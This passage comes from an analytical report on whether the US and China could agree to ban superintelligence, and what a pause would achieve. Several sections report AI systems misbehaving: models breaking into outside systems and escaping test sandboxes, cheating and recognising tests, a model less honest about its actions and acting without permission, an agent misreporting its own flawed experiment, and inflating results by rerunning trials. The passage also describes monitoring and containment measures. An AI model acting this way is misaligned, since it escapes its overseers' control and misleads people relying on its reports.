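Chinese officials have been more willing than Trump to talk about the dangers of AI. At the White House, Xi said the two countries had the "capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control. An American official told the Los Angeles Times that the remark reflected growing concern in China about whether either government could contain the technology. The head of China's Ministry of State Security has also called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks.

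China's government does not want to slow down, at least on the terms Dario Amodei proposed. When a reporter asked on 14 September about his plan, which would also keep advanced chips from China, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) adds that the state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". The ministry wants countries to develop AI in an "open and inclusive" way, according to *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* (NDTV Profit).

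Guo was rejecting a plan designed to keep China behind, so his answer doesn't show how China would respond to an offer of equal limits. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute says the obvious question in Beijing is, if Americans want China's help with safety while denying it computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" An agreement would probably have to relax the chip controls somewhat.

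The United States, meanwhile, is tightening its chip controls. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department issued a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips remotely through data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Bessent's own department helped draft the latest restrictions, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. China calls the accusation a smear, but it has strengthened members of Congress who want tighter controls. Zhu Feng, an international relations scholar at Nanjing University, called the meeting the friendliest of the year but did not expect it to change America's basic choice to compete.

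Almost any government can accept the phrase "human control", because it doesn't require anyone to give anything up. Xi also promotes open-source AI as part of China's leadership in the Global South. That policy would be hard to combine with a ban, since nobody can recall downloaded models.

### The accord the White House chose instead

On 29 September, three days after refusing to put on the brakes, Trump signed a two-page accord with the heads of six companies. Infosecurity Magazine lists Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Huang of Nvidia. It asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

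1. Staff monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. They look for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and make sure models do not break into computer systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company assesses the controls.
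4. A committee of independent directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

These are sensible precautions, and the third resembles Amodei's plan for outside evaluators. None of them limits how capable a model may become or how quickly it may get there. A company could comply with all four layers while training a model ten times as large as its last one.

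The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and said those present believed in "tremendous self-regulation", according to MyJoyOnline's *Trump rules out joint US-China venture to develop AI*. The signatories accepted that governments might eventually make the measures law, and promised to follow them in the meantime. The accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks its promise, though the company would risk embarrassment.

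The accord could still help with a later agreement, because inspectors would have an easier job if companies already kept records of what they trained and let outsiders check them. But it also gives Trump an answer to anyone who asks for binding rules, and it covers no Chinese company.

### Bills for a ban and calls at the United Nations

Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the British Parliament, introduced a bill on 8 September that would prohibit superintelligence in Britain and require the government to lead efforts towards an international ban. Miotti, whose organisation ControlAI is behind the bill, calls it the first of its kind in the world. Three days after Jacob Coxon's warning, more than 70 parliamentarians from several parties asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to adopt it.

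Bills from members outside the government rarely become law in Britain unless ministers support them. If this one passed, it would affect one of the leading developers, Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, though Google could move the work. The duty to promote a treaty might therefore matter more than the ban at home. It would require the government to raise the subject at summits where the United States and China prefer other topics.

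In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented their bill on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, with a seat in the Cabinet, to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Sanders and Casar also want the government to work towards an international ban.

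Sanders and Casar will almost certainly have to reintroduce their bill, because bills that have not passed by early January 2027 lapse with the present Congress. Sanders is an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Casar is a Democrat. Their bill would need Republican votes to pass the Senate, and many more to override a veto. ControlAI has congressional offices in both parties looking at a narrower draft, which would ban superintelligence but allow other AI development. The vice president, JD Vance, has told AI companies "if you're building Frankenstein, stop", but that was not an endorsement of either proposal.

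The United Nations General Assembly opened in the same week as the Washington summit. Aguirre recounts that on 21 September the UN-backed scientific panel on AI warned that safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The next day the secretary-general, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing", and the presidents of France and Finland wanted stronger controls. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On 23 September Sam Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

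None of these calls was for a ban, and 22 countries is a small share of the UN's 193 members. But smaller countries do have some power. Aguirre wants every country to bar companies from its market if they cannot meet basic safety requirements. A large group of countries could do this without Trump's agreement and make it expensive for American companies to fall short, but it would not stop a company that cared more about building superintelligence than about sales abroad.

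### The pressures on both sides

A Politico poll published in late September found that two in three Americans think there is at least a "moderate" risk that AI could destroy humanity, and that 44% of Trump supporters would prefer a pause in AI development. AP-NORC's October 2026 poll found that most adults think AI is developing too fast. The Future of Life Institute's earlier figure of 64% concerned only superintelligence.

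These questions measure different things, since someone can think AI is moving too fast and want better rules without wanting a pause. Someone who wants a pause may also change their mind on hearing that China would continue. The 44% probably matters most for Trump because it comes from his own voters, though it is still a minority of them. About two weeks after Republicans lost ground in the November midterm elections, he said that AI needed careful watching, but the timing may be a coincidence.

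Company heads add to the pressure. Altman wrote in September that "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". In November Alexandr Wang of Meta found it "hard to imagine" people staying in control of an AI 1,000 times smarter than they are. VOA reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared Wang's essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. But the executives mostly ask for testing and coordination, and Amodei warns about a Chinese lead almost as strongly as about losing control, so politicians can quote him for or against a ban.

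Accidents have had a more visible effect on policy. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta have disclosed similar escapes from tests. The White House accord addresses models that break into systems, which suggests that the administration had noticed these incidents. So far, though, accidents have led to better monitoring inside companies but no limits on what they may build.

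Trump thinks the United States is winning the AI race. He told reporters that people who want to slow down are trying to "stop our progress, because we're leading China by a lot". A leader who believes this will see a halt as giving up a victory. Trump could also see it as a way to keep the lead, since both countries would stop where they are, but he has shown no sign of that.

Investors would lose money, at least at first. Shares in chipmakers, including Micron, Intel and AMD, fell by as much as 7% after the company heads called for a slowdown, according to a headline in NDTV Profit. That slowdown would still allow training. Under a ban, AI companies could use much of their computing capacity to run existing models, but investors are paying for better ones.

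Armies have their own reasons to keep developing AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their enemies. If one side's systems can plan an attack in minutes, the other will want systems at least as fast. The understanding reached in Shenzhen would keep people involved in these decisions but leave both countries free to improve the AI that advises them.

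Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said in ABC News's *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI for competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Other analysts in the article also thought substantial cooperation was unlikely soon, though they saw room for modest steps.

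### How fear changes the incentives

A simple game shows why the fear of losing control matters so much. Suppose two governments each give 10 points to advancing alone and 1 point to stopping alone. Each gives 6 points to both advancing, because both get better AI, and 5 points to both stopping.

| | The other country stops | The other country advances |
|---|---|---|
| This country stops | 5 | 1 |
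| This country advances | 10 | 6 |

Each government scores higher by advancing, whatever the other does. Both also prefer a race, at 6 points, to a joint halt, at 5, so they have nothing to negotiate. This view is close to how Trump talks about AI.

Now suppose there is a chance, p, that advanced AI escapes control and destroys both countries, whichever of them built it. If that outcome scores 0, the score for any outcome in which somebody advances must be multiplied by 1 − p:

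| Chance of catastrophe if anyone advances | Both stop | Only this country advances | Only the other advances | Both advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 9 | 0.9 | 5.4 |
| 30% | 5 | 7 | 0.7 | 4.2 |
| 60% | 5 | 4 | 0.4 | 2.4 |

When p is 10%, both governments still prefer to race. Above about 17%, where 6 × (1 − p) falls below 5, both would rather stop together. But each would gain by cheating, so an agreement would need inspections and a credible response to violations, as in Gan's model. Above 50%, neither gains by cheating if the other has really stopped. Even then, a government that thinks the other is cheating does better by joining the race (2.4 points against 0.4), so an agreement would still need verification.

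The scores are invented, and the result depends heavily on how much worse extinction scores than falling behind. With extinction at 0 and falling behind at 1, this government regards extinction as only slightly worse than losing to its rival. If extinction scores −14 instead, both governments prefer a joint halt once the risk passes 5%, and cheating stops being worthwhile at about 21%. Two officials could therefore accept Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% and still disagree about a treaty, because one thinks a Chinese victory would be nearly as bad as extinction.

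Both governments also have to share the fear. If Chinese leaders put the risk at 60% and American leaders put it at 1%, the Americans will carry on and the Chinese will do better by carrying on too. A halt would also be worth less to the country that is behind. If China gave a joint halt 4 points because it would freeze the American lead, then with extinction back at 0, China would prefer to stop only when the risk passed 33%. On this reasoning the Americans should be keener to stop than the Chinese, but in public they are more reluctant, mainly because their president does not believe in the danger.

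### What would raise or lower the odds

The event most likely to change this is an accident that kills people or does enormous damage, and that both governments blame on an AI nobody controlled. The Cuban Missile Crisis similarly helped produce the test ban. Liao expects military AI to make fatal mistakes repeatedly "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". Relying on such an accident would be dangerous, because if MIRI is right about superintelligence, the first one serious enough to change governments' minds could kill everyone.

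Less dramatic events could help too. An American offer to relax some chip controls in return for inspections would test whether China objects to any slowdown or only to an unequal one. American negotiators cannot currently promise that their own companies will stop, but they could if a law let the US government block training runs. If the two governments agreed on what counts as an AI incident and then reported one, each would have some evidence that the other keeps its word.

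A worsening trade dispute would make all of this harder. The current truce between the United States and China runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. More chip restrictions, or proof of large-scale smuggling, would give Chinese and American officials less reason to trust each other's inspectors. If a Chinese model clearly overtook the American ones, Trump might want a halt because he no longer thought he was winning, but Xi might then see no reason to stop.

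## Whether the time gained would make AI safer and better governed

If the United States and China signed a ban anyway, AI would stop becoming more capable, but that alone would not make it safer to resume development. The value of the time gained would depend on how much researchers could learn from existing models, whether governments would write better rules, and how quickly companies could later reach the capabilities they would have had without the ban.

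### What researchers could learn from today's models

Safety researchers already have plenty to study in current models, which sometimes cheat on tasks, mislead users and behave differently when they notice a test. Anthropic warned in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more often than researchers can tell, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. A model might even do badly on purpose, for example to attract less monitoring.

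Without a stronger model, researchers could still spend years building more realistic tests, looking inside a model for signs that it has recognised a test, and comparing ways of training it not to cheat. Some of this work already produces usable advice. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI recommended that automated graders not see a model's written reasoning. If training rewards reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to hide what it is doing.

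A ban would also give researchers time to find out why training goes wrong. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra within weeks of GPT-6 Astra, but cancelled the release. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's account, in which the new model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to push ahead without permission. OpenAI moved on to later versions and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Without the pressure to release a model, its researchers could have spent a year studying the failure.

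The same case suggests a limit to what they would learn. The two models were closely related, yet GPT-6.1 behaved worse. If good behaviour does not reliably carry over from one model to its immediate successor, it is hard to be confident that it would carry over to a superintelligence.

METR's reviews also support this. In August Anthropic said that it did not need to pause and cited its risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. In October METR reviewed the report's section on misalignment. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right and its models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July 2026, but mainly because they were not capable enough to cause one, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident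 that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if it existed. METR's May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic report had also accepted the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate.

This is a fairly good argument for a ban, since a ban would keep models at the limited capability that METR thinks is keeping people safe. The models have improved since July, so a ban now would preserve somewhat less of that protection. It also means that much safety research remains to be done, because if the models' weakness is the main protection, researchers have to find another before anyone builds more capable models.

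Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in much more advanced systems, when people could no longer recover from a failure. If a model has no chance of taking over its company's computers, researchers can't observe what it would do with such a chance. Amodei dismissed the models of 2023 as too simple for researchers to learn much about deception from them. The models of 2026 could be too simple in some other way, and nobody will know until there are stronger ones to compare them with.

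The rules of a ban could also limit safety research. Under the MIRI draft, researchers could run and examine today's best models and retrain them with up to 10²³ FLOP, but they could not train a new frontier model by a different method to see whether it was more honest. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), also from MIRI, considers an exception for a single project under tight security and monitoring. It suggests that a long moratorium might eventually include an international project to develop advanced AI slowly, and leaves most of the details for later, when more people would be working on them.

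How long all this would take depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates how much difference it makes. In the main scenario, AI takes 18 months at full speed to go from automating software engineering to beating top human experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance that people lose control on the way. Gan takes both figures from the AI Futures Project's judgements. To limit the final model's danger to about 1% a month, safety research has to reduce it about 57-fold, or halve it 5.8 times. If a company put all its computing power into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, so all 5.8 would take about 17 months.

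That is close to the extra year or two Amodei asked for, but it assumes that researchers could halve the danger every 2.9 months. If each halving took a year, they would need nearly six years, and if it took five years, they would need 29. If they could halve the danger only three times before they had learned all they could from present models, no ban would be long enough unless it allowed them to build something stronger. Even success leaves some danger, since one of Gan's policies still has an 8% chance of catastrophe at the lowest productivity that lets it keep to the limit.

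Safety research might speed up if a ban led more researchers to work on it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* repeats a documentary's figures of more than 20,000 people working on human-level AI and fewer than 200 focused on safety. The second number looks too low, but even if 1,000 people worked on safety, moving a tenth of the 20,000 would triple that number. Many of the 20,000 would presumably build products on existing models instead. Companies would have a strong reason to pay for safety research only if progress in it would end the ban.

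### What OpenAI did with two pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its own work twice in 2026, which gives a small sample of how a company uses the time.

The first pause followed the July break-in at Hugging Face and early signs that Astra might reach "Critical", the highest level of cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's rules. Fortune (2026) reported in July that OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a more limited step, a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. On 18 August the company's largest planned run was still on hold, but smaller training runs continued.

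OpenAI used the time to better isolate its research computers from the internet and extend its monitoring. Software now inspects a model's internal activity at every token and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators. If they raise an alarm, staff have 30 minutes to show it is false; otherwise, they should stop the work. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for whatever it watches. Fortune (2026) noted one weakness, that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its real aims.

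On 20 September another agent escaped through a gap in its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot, although its training task gave it only a stored copy of the web. OpenAI paused training, evaluation and most tool use for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that the company also abandoned the model involved, even though the training process had correctly penalised what it did. The pause lasted 11 days, until 1 October, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

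According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and teams of its strongest models keep trying to break out so that engineers can find the gaps first. A central control can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A model must also pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

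That is a lot of improvement for 25 days of partial stopping. Almost all of it was in containment and monitoring, where engineers already knew roughly what to do. Nobody could have solved alignment in that time, and OpenAI did not claim to have done so. During the first pause, OpenAI also failed to find the gap that an agent used a month later. On this evidence, a short pause helps a company do work it has put off, but helps much less with problems that nobody understands.

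The pauses also interrupted safety work. Researchers can't evaluate a model they are not allowed to run, and in August OpenAI couldn't restart its safety and alignment experiments until it had moved them to secure systems. A ban that left existing models in use would mostly avoid this problem.

### Whether laws would catch up

Under a ban, AI would at least stop advancing while legislators wrote laws for it. The table lists three laws alongside Epoch AI's capability index. For the two American laws, it uses the index's average rise of 14 points a year since September 2024.

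| Law | Introduced | Final approval | Duties for frontier developers begin | Time taken | Rise in the index's top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2025 | 51 months | At least 12 points after GPT-4 came out |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months | About 14 points |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months | About 26 points |

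While New York was introducing fairly modest rules, AI advanced about twice as far as it did between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, a gap of 12 points. The true figure is probably higher, because progress has been faster lately. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the speed-up at Anthropic, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. It takes effect in January 2027, but the annual independent audits that distinguish it from the other state laws do not start until 2028. If the index kept rising 14 points a year, it would gain another 21 points between the signing and the first audits.

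California took 23 months, counting from the introduction of SB 1047, a tougher bill that occupied its legislature for most of 2024 before the governor vetoed it that September. The state looks quick only if you start counting in 2025. The European Union's 2021 proposal included little on general-purpose models because hardly anyone outside the field was using them. When ChatGPT appeared, negotiators had to write a new set of rules halfway through. Under a ban, new AI systems would not disrupt negotiations in this way.

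The laws do affect what companies do. For example, OpenAI has published a document explaining how it meets the Californian and European rules. But the laws mostly require companies to write safety policies, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, and none of them limits how capable a model may be. A legislature that takes two years to require incident reports would probably need longer to decide who may build a superintelligence and on what terms.

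It is less clear that legislators would use the time, because they might turn to other issues if a ban made AI seem safe. Most of the action on AI governance in 2026 came after accidents. Within about three months of the Hugging Face break-in, the White House had reached its accord with the companies, the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into AI laboratories, and OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to admit outside evaluators. California has since sued OpenAI over what its attorney general counts as 80 incidents of lost control, and OpenAI has signed agreements with four evaluators, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports.

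A lot of work remains on the independent evaluation of AI companies. Tom's Guide points out that companies still have considerable control over what evaluators see and investigate. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Accenture, a consulting firm that was already its business partner, and Anthropic will pay for the work. A group of evaluators has published a letter arguing that nobody with other significant business with a company should evaluate it. A short law could settle this, and a year without new frontier models would be a good time to pass one.

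Earlier halts to nuclear tests and genetic research suggest that a pause is more likely to produce rules when those who paused need them in order to resume. The biologists who halted experiments in 1974 needed rules before they could restart, and they soon agreed on some. The governments that stopped nuclear tests in 1958 were free to resume without a treaty, and they eventually did so.

A ban would be more likely to produce good laws if it could not end without them. AI companies would then lobby hard for legislation, but they would also want it to be weak. One warning is Anthropic's leaked draft bill, which Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes as not clearly better than no bill, because it would override so much state law. Governments could reduce the risk of a weak law by agreeing at the start of the ban on the minimum that a law must contain.

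### Whether AI would leap ahead afterwards

The overhang after a ban would depend on how many chips companies had stockpiled. Suppose the computing power available for training grows k-fold a year and training stops for T years. The first run afterwards can then be

kᵀ

times as large as the last one before the ban, provided that it uses the same share of the world's chips.

The world's stock of AI computing power is on course to grow about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the first training run after a three-year ban could be about 16 times as large as one just before the ban (2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5).

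Suppose the agreement also caps chip production at its present level. Factories would then add about 60% of today's stock every year, while old chips wore out. If a chip lasts five years, the stock would level off at about three times its present size.

| Length of the halt | First run afterwards, if chips grow 2.5-fold a year | First run afterwards, if chip production stays at its present level |
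|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.5 times as large | 1.6 times |
| 3 years | 16 times | 2.7 times |
| 5 years | 98 times | 3 times |
| 10 years | About 9,500 times | 3 times |

The ten-year figure without a cap is unrealistic. Companies would still want chips to run existing models, but few investors would pay for thousands of times as many. Over shorter periods, the estimate could be too low. Gan assumes that computing power grows fourfold a year, which would make the first run after three years 64 times as large.

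Capping chips deals with only part of the overhang, because training methods would also improve. If better methods cut the computation needed to a third each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, three years of research would be equivalent to a 27-fold increase in computing power. Growth in chips would bring the total increase to about 420-fold, which a cap on chips alone would reduce to about 70-fold. If a research ban also held the yearly gain from better methods to 1.2-fold, the total would be less than fivefold. A halt that covers only large training runs therefore postpones most of the progress it was meant to prevent.

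Even a 420-fold jump would not make AI more capable than it would have been without a ban. Companies that never stopped would have had the same chips and methods by then, and probably better ones, since stronger models would have helped with the research. The danger is that companies might skip the intermediate models once a ban ended. Without a ban, they would have released several models over those three years, and people could have noticed problems in each before the next arrived.

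Computing power that builds up during a pause can also make a restart safer. In Gan's scenario, a company normally uses half of its computing power to make models more capable. If it waits a year while its computing power quadruples, it can follow the same path of development with an eighth of the new total and use the rest for safety research or customers. The company would reach each stage a year late, but having done far more safety work.

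No company with rivals would hold back like this voluntarily, so the agreement would have to require it of all of them. Finke suggests raising the limit on training in steps. Starting from MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, two tenfold increases would allow training runs roughly as large as the largest of early 2026. Inspectors could study the models trained under the first increase before allowing the second.

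### How a ban would end

Somebody would have to decide when to take the first step. Scher and colleagues, quoted by Finke, suggest two other conditions besides a cautious global project: an "established consensus" that methods for aligning superintelligence work, and strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI.

Conditions like these would be unusual. Finke looked at eight sets of treaties on weapons and the environment, and none of them specifies an achievement that would end it. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied member can leave. Finke then graded the possible ways of relaxing a limit on AI training:

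| What would relax the limit | Tracks the real danger | Easy to verify | Leaves governments free to decide | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the agreement | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A member withdraws after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
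| Enough progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that a new body writes later | Depends on the conditions | Depends on the conditions | High | Medium |

The grades are one researcher's judgement, and the "medium" for an absence of incidents seems generous. Finke admits that safe behaviour from frozen models would be little evidence of how stronger ones would behave, and that someone who wanted to prolong the ban could cause incidents on purpose. But the general pattern is convincing. The condition most closely tied to the danger would be new to treaties and is harder to verify than a date.

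A vague condition for ending the ban, such as scientific consensus, leaves room for argument about who counts as an expert and how many have to agree. Governments could appoint a council to decide, but its members might weigh unemployment against extinction differently than the governments would. Companies with billions of dollars at stake would pay for research that showed AI was safe. People who never wanted superintelligence would have reason to keep finding new doubts. The ban could end too early or never end, and each side would think it was following the agreement.

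Precise conditions for ending a ban are easier to check, but companies might meet them without making AI safe. Finke describes an experiment by Zou and colleagues in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers out of a protected model, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If a ban could have ended once a model passed the first test, a company might have claimed a pass.

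The same could happen with a safety case, a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe. Engineers use safety cases for aircraft and nuclear plants, and OpenAI now wants to build them for AI, though it calls them an "aspirational north star". In its case for the training run in September, OpenAI assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false. A safety case is still better than no argument, because engineers can look for mistakes in it, but an agreement that accepted one as proof would depend on whoever checked its assumptions.

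If a ban ends on a fixed date, nobody has to judge whether AI is safe. But the ban can end when researchers are nowhere near ready, and companies that expect this can spend the last year or two preparing their largest training runs. Everyone who wants to influence the decision also knows exactly when to apply pressure. Governments could still use the date as a deadline for agreeing on something better.

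A political vote would leave the decision to governments, which, at least in democracies, are accountable to the public in a way that a council of experts is not. But governments may respond more to the latest accident or election than to the evidence, and the result depends heavily on what happens if the members disagree. Under MIRI's draft, the restrictions would stay in force, so either the United States or China could keep them indefinitely by refusing to relax them. Under Finke's five-year plan, a deadlock would end the agreement.

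MIRI's default is the better choice for someone who thinks superintelligence built too early would probably kill everyone, and Finke's is better for someone who fears a permanent ban or gives weight to the people who would die waiting. A compromise would keep the limit in force unless the members agree to raise it, but commit them in advance to one small increase if developers pass tests that all sides chose at the start. Neither country could then block every increase, and a mistake would do less harm than if the whole limit ended at once.

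Inspectors' decisions about whether to approve each step would still depend on the tests. METR, whose staff have examined frontier models from inside the companies, is not confident that current methods would reveal a higher risk. Until that changes, inspectors could approve a step they should have refused.

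## What work would still need people if AI stayed at its present level

People would work alongside the models of late 2026 until governments agreed to end the ban, perhaps for decades. Hamilton and colleagues thought people would then still be "in the driving seat", but they rated the AI of the time as perhaps a middling postgraduate who still made mistakes. Today's models can do far more, so the claim needs another look.

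A ban would stop AI from becoming more capable, but existing AI could still spread through workplaces, schools and homes. Whether existing models also became cheaper and easier to use would depend on what the agreement allowed.

### How frozen models could become more useful

Better software around a model can help as much as a better model. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a Robocurve experiment in which OpenAI's Astra used robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, at an average AI processing cost of $164. The researchers then gave it tools to adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once. The same model succeeded in all 10 attempts, about four times as fast and for $13 each. A ban on training would still allow this kind of improvement, though ten attempts at one task are weak evidence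 of how much it helps.

Prices are harder to predict. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol beat the older GPT-6 Astra on a test of everyday tasks at about a seventh of the cost. That saving came with a new model, and a ban would mostly forbid new models. Better chips could still make existing models cheaper to run. If chip performance per dollar keeps growing by a factor of 1.5 each year, the cost of running the same model would fall by a factor of about 58 in ten years. MIRI's draft agreement restricts research into better chips, so it would prevent much of this fall.

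AI is already too expensive for some work. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks aren't valuable enough to justify the price of Claude Fable 5.2. If the same model cost a fiftieth as much, it would be worth using for some of them, and jobs would keep changing for years after AI stopped improving.

### What the models can do alone

Models do best when somebody has already specified the task and a computer can check the answer. In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested Fable 5.1 on 21 real tasks in Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building websites. The model succeeded in 58 of 63 attempts and solved 20 of the 21 tasks at least once. The 63 attempts cost $75 in total, not much more than an American developer earns in an hour.

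AI models have more trouble with routine office work. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* ranks them on requests that someone in a small simulated company might get. Scores depend only on the data a model leaves behind, not on its own account of what it did. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 53.9% when Anthropic released Fable 5.2, according to the Hindustan Times. The best score on human resources tasks is 43%.

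The same models can do very well when given more freedom. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, asked Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn $20,000 a year and take 20 minutes of his time a month. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* reports that the model considered 22 ideas and chose a service telling equipment salespeople about planned park and water projects. It read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick thinks the model is almost as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He excludes physical work and dealing with people from this assessment, and notes that using a computer is only one part of most jobs.

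Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on the regular work of their employer, Epoch AI. The best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria for an employee's work, but the group would have rejected or sent back their work on every task. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing, and it reported this as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 could already make an acceptable basic chart on the first try most of the time, so Epoch AI dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it.

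In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with the models a freeze would now preserve. None of the six models it tested met the standard for an employee.

Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* is a broader test, made up of 240 real paid freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work. An AI agent passes a project only if a client would accept its work from a hired professional. When the test came out, the best agent passed 2.5% of projects. Less than eight months later, Fable 5 passed 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Better software around the models contributed to the rise, and today's models would probably score higher.

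Even a perfect score on the benchmark would not mean that AI could replace freelancers. The projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, as Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, but in an ordinary job, working out what the client needs can be much of the work.

### Whether AI can do research by itself

AI research is the most important case, because a ban would be much harder to enforce if existing models could do that research alone. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a training method. They compared the results with a method that people had recently invented, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither Fable 5 nor Sol had seen that method. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how slowly it trained.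 Fable 5's method did not help at all.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score. Fable 5 wrote in its working that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". GPT-6 Astra scored higher than either, but it had probably memorised the human method.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each, and asked the papers' own authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the design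 of a study, the agents added caveats and carried on.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew an AI had written what they were reading. They might also have preferred their own way of answering the question. But a second model failed in much the same ways, and the AI reviewers had already found many of the same faults.

These findings are consistent with Amodei's claim that AI is speeding up AI research. If agents do the engineering, a researcher with good judgement can try many more ideas. The findings also suggest that a secret project under a ban would still need a few good researchers, but could manage with far fewer assistants. The need for good researchers is only provisionally reassuring, since most of these experiments used models older than the ones a freeze would preserve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*,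 add that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

### How checking limits what people hand over

Most of the models in these tests could save somebody time, even when they failed. Suppose a person needs h hours to do a task and c hours to check an AI's attempt. The attempt is acceptable with probability p, and otherwise the person starts again from scratch. Using AI then saves time if

c < p × h

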